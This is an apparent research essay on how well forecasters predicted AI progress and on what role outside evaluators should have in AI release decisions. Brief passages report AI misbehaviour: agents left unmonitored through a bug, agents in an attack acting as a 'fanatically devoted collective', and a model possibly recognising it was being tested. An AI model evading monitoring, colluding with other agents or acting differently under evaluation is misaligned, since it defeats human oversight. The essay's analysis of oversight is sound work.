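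In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, but the record doubled within three weeks of the survey's opening. A further improvement of about 10 percent by the end of December would put the record above the experts' median.

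The same surveys suggest that superforecasters have changed their views more than experts have. In 2022, they expected slower progress on AI tests than the experts did. By 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Over nine months, the superforecasters' forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts' rose 0.20. The experts still tended to predict more progress on the panel's questions in late 2025. But a company that discounts superforecasters because of their 2022 forecasts may be adjusting for an error that many of them have already noticed.

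Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on a test of forecasting by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. By the summer of 2026, several models were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) also reports a narrowing gap on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the professionals had won clearly a year earlier but ten professional forecasters now beat the ten best AI systems by a margin well within the range of chance.

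The panel's question remains open because it requires models to beat superforecasters, not just match them, though even the earliest median forecast now looks slightly late. If the trend continues, a developer will be able to get short-range forecasts from its own models that are as good as a superforecaster's. It would then have less reason to ask superforecasters about next year's test scores, and more reason to ask them about the long-range questions on which neither they nor the models have a record.

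### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some outsiders have expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on quantitative measures and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, they raised the preliminary figure to about 75 percent.

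At 65 percent of the predicted pace, a year's worth of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75 percent it takes 16. These errors are fairly small for such a detailed scenario, but they add up. At the slower pace, the progression from automated coding to superhuman AI would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting within 2027, and the authors expect further delays as growth in computing power and staff slows.

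The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depended on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives a pace of 75 percent for 2025, while averaging over categories of predictions gives 65 percent. It is a good sign that they preferred the category method, which made them look worse.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is much more critical. Using data that OpenAI and Google had released by November 2026 about how their own staff use AI, Naam argues that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than either predicted. METR's tests use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had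 not released comparable detail, so the results could differ there.

If Naam is right, outsiders could have underestimated test scores while overestimating practical ability. A forecaster who expected low scores on MATH might have been roughly right about how useful AI would be in an office. The revenue figures are evidence against this, because companies and consumers bought about twice as much AI as even an enthusiastic group had expected.

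### Whether insiders did better

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were closer but still too low. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well, and therefore ranks the leaders above the outsiders on the pace of progress.

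The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had graded five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders: Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site collects the most attention-getting predictions, so its grades are weak evidence of what the same people would have answered in a careful survey.

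The two verdicts differ mainly because of how they score a near miss. Suppose a leader predicts something within six months, an outsider expects it to take five years, and it happens after one year. On the yes-or-no question of whether it happened within six months, the leader was wrong and the outsider was right, but the leader was off by only six months and the outsider by four years. A company planning its safeguards should care more about the size of the error, while one judging whether a capability will exist at its next release needs the yes-or-no answer.

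In neither comparison did both sides answer the same set of questions. The closest match is between Musk's prediction for 2025 and the tournament participants' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, which had medians of 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The participants were right that it would not arrive by 2025, but their definition differed from Musk's, and being right about 2025 doesn't show that 2046 or 2060 is a good forecast.

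Other pairs of forecasts cover similar topics but set different thresholds. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth $1 billion will appear "pretty soon". The median expert on the panel expects three companies with five or fewer full-time employees to reach $10 billion each by the end of 2032. Both could be right, because the panel's question requires ten times the value with at most half the staff.

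Outsiders did better in the one remaining case, which is loosely matched, and the leaders did better in Todd's broader comparison. This is too little evidence to conclude that insiders forecast AI better or worse than outsiders. The panel could provide a fairer test, because its members from AI companies answer the same questions as everyone else. But few of those questions have resolved, and few of the members work at the leading companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field.

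### From underestimated progress to underestimated risk

If outsiders have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, they may have underestimated its danger too. The argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders expected AI to do worse on tests than it did.
2. Better test results mean that AI with dangerous abilities will arrive sooner than outsiders expected.
3. A catastrophe is more likely if such AI arrives sooner.
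4. Outsiders have not already raised their estimates of the risk to allow for this.

The evidence for the first premise is good, with exceptions such as *AI 2027* and the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. It is less clear whether test results are a guide to dangerous abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its time horizon does not measure how long an AI can act by itself, which is closer to what people worried about loss of control have in mind.

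Some direct evidence suggests that outsiders also underestimate dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates its models' potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that this rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. A model could earn the higher rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Epoch AI notes that many forecasters correctly doubted the first but did not expect the second. It also cites a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help non-experts. Still, events with a 30 percent chance should happen fairly often, and a higher rating is a company's judgment about its model rather than an attack.

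The argument is weakest in its step from faster progress to greater risk. Earlier AI leaves less time to prepare, and LEAP's experts agree that speed matters. But their answers imply an overall risk of roughly 4 to 8 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If they went from thinking rapid progress unlikely to being certain of it, that estimate would rise only to 10 percent, at most about two and a half times as high.

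The skeptics in the 2023 study have even less to correct. They already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. Even if their 0.12 percent risk of an existential catastrophe depended entirely on that happening, raising the 90 percent to 100 would increase the risk only to 0.12/0.9, or 0.13 percent. Their risk estimate is low because they expect society to have a long time to adapt once AI is very capable, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about how long society will have.

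Evidence about how society responds would affect their estimate more. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which suggests people are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected. Public concern grew less than forecasters expected, and governments may act more slowly if few voters care. Both results are reasons to be slightly less confident that the transition will be slow and careful, although one year of revenue and one opinion poll cannot show how governments would react to a disaster.

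Outsiders may also have corrected some of the error already. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. No comparable surveys track the same people's estimates of catastrophe, so nobody can tell how much those estimates already reflect the surprise. Correcting a 2026 forecast further because of errors made in 2022 could count the same evidence twice.

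Events will not soon show whether AI experts or superforecasters are more accurate about catastrophic AI risk. In 2022, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, that outcome will have been only 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts'. Forecasts of smaller disasters would be more informative, because such disasters are more likely and the estimates could prove too high or too low.

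Surprises about AI's behavior may be more informative too. Ajeya Cotra, the investigator who was surprised by the Hugging Face attack, had placed third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. She had forecast test scores unusually well, but that had not prepared her for what OpenAI's agents were doing.

Given this record, a company that puts the risk at 1 percent has little excuse for ignoring the panel's estimate. In its known errors about AI, the panel mostly predicted too little progress, so correcting them would move its estimate further from the company's. Even if the panel became certain that progress would be slow, it would still put the risk at 2 percent. A company that thinks the panel is too worried has to show that the panel is wrong about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and no forecast that has resolved so far tests that directly.

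## Advice, vote or veto in a developer's decision

A company that cannot show that the panel is wrong still has to decide whether to release its model. How much outsiders matter at that point depends partly on how far the company believes them and partly on the role it has given them. There are four possible roles:

- Outsiders give advice that the company is free to ignore.
- Outsiders give advice that the company has to answer in public, with reasons.
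- Outsiders vote alongside the company's own decision-makers.
- Outsiders can veto a release, whatever the company thinks.

Advice that the company may ignore works only if it changes somebody's mind. Requiring the company to answer the advice adds some pressure, because it has to give reasons that people can check later. If it replies that a safeguard solves the problem, and the safeguard fails three months afterward, people can see that the answer was wrong.

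A single outside vote may have little influence. Suppose four insiders and one outsider decide on a release by majority, and each insider independently has a 90 percent chance of favoring it. The outsider's vote changes the result only if the insiders split two against two, which happens about 5 percent of the time (6 × 0.9² × 0.1²). A veto would let the outsider block the release however the insiders voted.

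A company that loses a vote or is vetoed can still think it was right. It can "comply in action, defy in thought", as Bostrom and colleagues put it, without believing that outsiders are wiser. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the rule still removes the unilateralist's curse because the most optimistic person no longer gets to decide for everyone.

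The company should also keep reporting its 1 percent estimate after it complies. If it raised the estimate to match its conduct, outsiders would lose the only estimate from people who know the model well, and they might mistake the new figure for confirmation of their own.

### When the exact weight does not matter

Suppose a release would bring a gain of 3 and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, in the same units. The company puts the chance that this release causes a catastrophe at 1 percent, and outsiders put it at 10 percent. These percentages are invented and, unlike the panel's figures, are about a single release. Releasing is worth 3 − 1 = 2 on the company's estimate and 3 − 10 = −7 on the outsiders'. The two sides would agree on the decision if they agreed on whether the chance was above or below 3 percent.

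If the company takes an ordinary weighted average, giving the outsiders a weight of w, its new estimate is 1 + 9w percent. This exceeds 3 percent when w is above 2/9, or about 22 percent. A company that can't decide whether outsiders deserve 30 or 50 percent of the weight doesn't need to settle the question, because the release looks wrong either way.

The weight would not matter if the gain were below 1 or above 10. Below 1, the company should hold back even on its own estimate, and above 10, it should go ahead even on the outsiders' estimate.

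The decision can depend on how the estimates are averaged. An average of log-odds, which suits estimates that differ because of noise, reaches 3 percent only when outsiders get 47 percent of the weight. With the 44 percent weight worked out earlier for a single unbiased outsider, this method gives 2.8 percent, so the release would go ahead. For weights between 22 and 47 percent, the company therefore has to work out why it disagrees with the outsiders before it can choose a method.

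None of this works unless the company has decided how much risk it would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in ordinary risk management, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyzes the risk. AI companies have mostly not done this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". If a company sets its threshold after hearing the outside estimate, it can easily set it above the estimate.

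### Irreversible harm and the option to wait

A company might give outsiders only 10 percent of the weight in its beliefs and still have good reason to do what they ask. The 22 percent threshold applies to a choice between releasing now and never releasing, but companies can usually wait.

Suppose that waiting six months would cost 0.5 of the gain, and that tests during those months would show whether the company's estimate or the outsiders' was right. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the outsiders are right, so its overall estimate of the risk is 1.9 percent. Releasing now is worth 3 − 1.9 = 1.1. If it waits, it will release only if the tests support its own estimate, so waiting is worth

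0.9 × (2.5 − 1) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35.

Waiting is the better choice if the developer gives the outsiders' view more than about 7 percent of the weight. Justifying abandoning the release would take more than three times that threshold.

A company can usually end a delay in releasing a model, but it cannot undo a catastrophe the model causes. If it could withdraw the model before any serious harm occurred, it could release now, learn from how people used it, and lose little if the outsiders who advised delay turned out to be right.

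The argument for delay depends on learning something during it. Six months of testing might show whether a safeguard can withstand skilled attackers, but not whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. An outsider with only that general worry could then ask for another six months. Developers should therefore give weight in the decision mainly to outsiders who can say what they would test and what result would satisfy them.

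Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies similar reasoning to the whole industry. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

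### What delay costs

The same essay contains the best case against delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, some people will die because a useful model came out late. In the example, if waiting six months lost 1.5, half the gain, outsiders would need a weight of about 18 percent, instead of 7, to make the delay worthwhile. This weakens the case for waiting, but a company could still justify a delay without giving outsiders much weight.

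Competition is harder to deal with. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, so that holding back would avoid only half of the risk. The company's own release would then add a risk of 0.5 percent by its own estimate and 5 percent by the outsiders', whose estimate would need 56 percent of the weight for the release to look wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the AI company employees who signed the open letter on pacing acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone.

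But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and they may then all release models that each would have held back if it had no rivals. The argument gives companies a reason to accept the same outside check at the same time, and a much weaker reason to ignore what outsiders say about the risk.

### Vetoes and the most alarmed outsider

If several outsiders each hold a veto, the most alarmed one decides whether the developer can proceed. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest estimate that a resolution would do harm. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace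 talks.

The earlier model of the curse can show how large the problem is. Suppose a release has a true value of either +1 or −1, and a developer and four outsiders each estimate it with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Each gets the sign wrong 16 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 16% | 16% |
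| The developer, with one outsider holding a veto | 2.5% | 29% |
| The developer, with four outsiders each holding a veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of all five | 3% | 3% |

The best arrangement depends on the stakes and on what share of proposed releases are harmful. Suppose a harmful release does 100 units of damage and blocking a good one does 3. One outside veto is better than leaving the decision to the developer if more than about 3 percent of proposed releases are harmful. Four separate vetoes are better than a majority vote only if more than about 35 percent are harmful. Few people think that a third of new models would cause a disaster, so giving every outsider a veto is much harder to defend than giving one to a single body.

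These figures assume independent errors. The more the outsiders' errors overlap, the more their four vetoes will behave like one.

A single veto-holder has drawbacks too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed outside evaluators but warned against letting a few organizations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can block something correct for that power by asking what they would believe if they were the most pessimistic person in the group, since their objection matters only when everyone else would go ahead. An outsider who follows this advice will block a release that looks clearly dangerous but allow one that looks slightly harmful on balance.

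Another complaint is that outsiders aren't held accountable for the benefits they prevent. People will blame an evaluator who approves a model that then causes a disaster, but nobody can name the patients a blocked model would have saved. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the company. In a catastrophe, people who neither work for the company nor own its shares would bear almost all of the loss of 100.

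Since neither developers nor outsiders bear the full consequences of their mistakes, it makes sense to split the decision. Outsiders can judge how likely harm is, or whether a safeguard passes a test everyone agreed on beforehand, while a body that answers to the public judges how much risk the benefits justify. A veto could also lapse after a few months unless its holder renews it with new evidence.

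### What companies have promised

AI companies' own safety frameworks give outsiders the weakest role, that of adviser. Charnock and colleagues quote passages in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI provides for it "when available and feasible". The company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it can choose not to seek advice, or ignore the advice it receives.

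Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most of the 12 frameworks they reviewed, including for steps as serious as pausing development. The frameworks often did not specify clearly who made the final decision or could veto it. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best practices found across the group would have scored 54 percent, so much of the vagueness was avoidable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since updated their frameworks, but the phrase "as appropriate" comes from the updated versions.

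In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did. The evaluators would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods are sound. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Checking and reporting are forms of advice. Amodei also wrote that pacing means giving outside evaluators time to confirm that models are safe. If Anthropic waited for that confirmation before each release, its evaluators would have something close to a veto.

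The terms agreed since then mostly concern publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot block findings from METR, which is in the top tier, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

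Under terms similar to METR's on this point, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

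Publication puts pressure on a company to respond but doesn't oblige it to. Charnock and colleagues recommend a duty to answer. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and the company would publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the company's board. In the paper, escalation to government is a later step, because companies may not accept it while the assessments are voluntary.

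None of these terms stops a company from choosing friendly evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This independence matters more when evaluators have more power over the decision. Bad advice from a business partner is easy to discount, but giving that partner a veto would mainly let the company claim that somebody independent had approved the release.

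The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, goes somewhat further than the frameworks. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models and controls what they can do.
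2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord requires the company's own board to act on the auditor's advice, but the public may never see the exchange. The accord does not set up a common auditor or require a particular method of testing, so two companies could both comply while facing very different scrutiny.

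Voluntary arrangements can be useful. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information useful to makers of biological weapons, and to seek outside advice before publishing them. The agreement had no legal force but may have helped. However, the journals had much less money at stake in each paper than an AI company has in a new model.

### What the law requires

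Signing the European Union's code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign have to ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. This requirement is stronger than "as appropriate" because the company has to obtain the advice, though it can still decide what to do with it.

Illinois SB 315 makes outside advice compulsory for large developers but gives outsiders no vote or veto. Developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to check whether safeguards work. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the company complied with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe, so a company could pass the audit and then release a model that the auditor considers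 dangerous.

California's SB 53 could make some voluntary promises enforceable. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised in its framework to respect an outside veto might therefore be fined for ignoring one. The fine would be trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and the rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

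Other industries give outsiders much more power. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses may not process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, and that every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation, without the government authority that bank supervisors and meat inspectors have.

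Some insiders want legal limits on developers' decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve itself and slow frontier development generally. Outlook India reports that Anthropic has argued for giving government the authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. That authority would be a veto, and the government would also answer to voters for any benefits lost by using it.

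### Decisions that outsiders changed, and some they did not

Cases of outside influence are hard to count because a company may never mention the private warning that led it to cancel a release, or may credit its evaluators for a delay it chose for its own reasons.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department overrode a release decision by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Outsiders can evidently veto a developer's decision, at least when they are the government. But the department cited only undefined national security concerns, so nobody can tell whether it acted on good evidence about the models.

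Evaluators have had a clearer effect on safeguards. During its first embedded assessment, METR found a bug that left agents at Anthropic unmonitored if other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. It had good reason to, since the repair was quick and didn't delay a product. A company's response to a finding like this is weak evidence of what it would do if an evaluator recommended cancelling a release.

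An outside finding, from METR, may also have contributed to Anthropic's change of policy. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack. He described the agents in the attack as a "fanatically devoted collective" and linked to METR's investigation. He also had evidence from inside Anthropic, so it is impossible to say how much difference the investigation made.

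On November 5, METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework.

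Anthropic answered in public the same day. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the many redactions by saying that the details could help others speed up too, and he promised new safety measures and an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its framework. In his reply, he did not announce a change to any training run or release. Amodei's November essay says that Anthropic has taken first steps toward following his proposed principles voluntarily, but he had been calling for a slower pace since September, so METR's report may not have prompted those steps.

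Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though Apollo, an outside evaluator, was concerned that the model might have recognized that it was being tested. If developers had a duty to answer such concerns, Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why this one didn't justify more time for testing.

Fear of losing their jobs may also keep employees from telling evaluators about problems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third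 parties.
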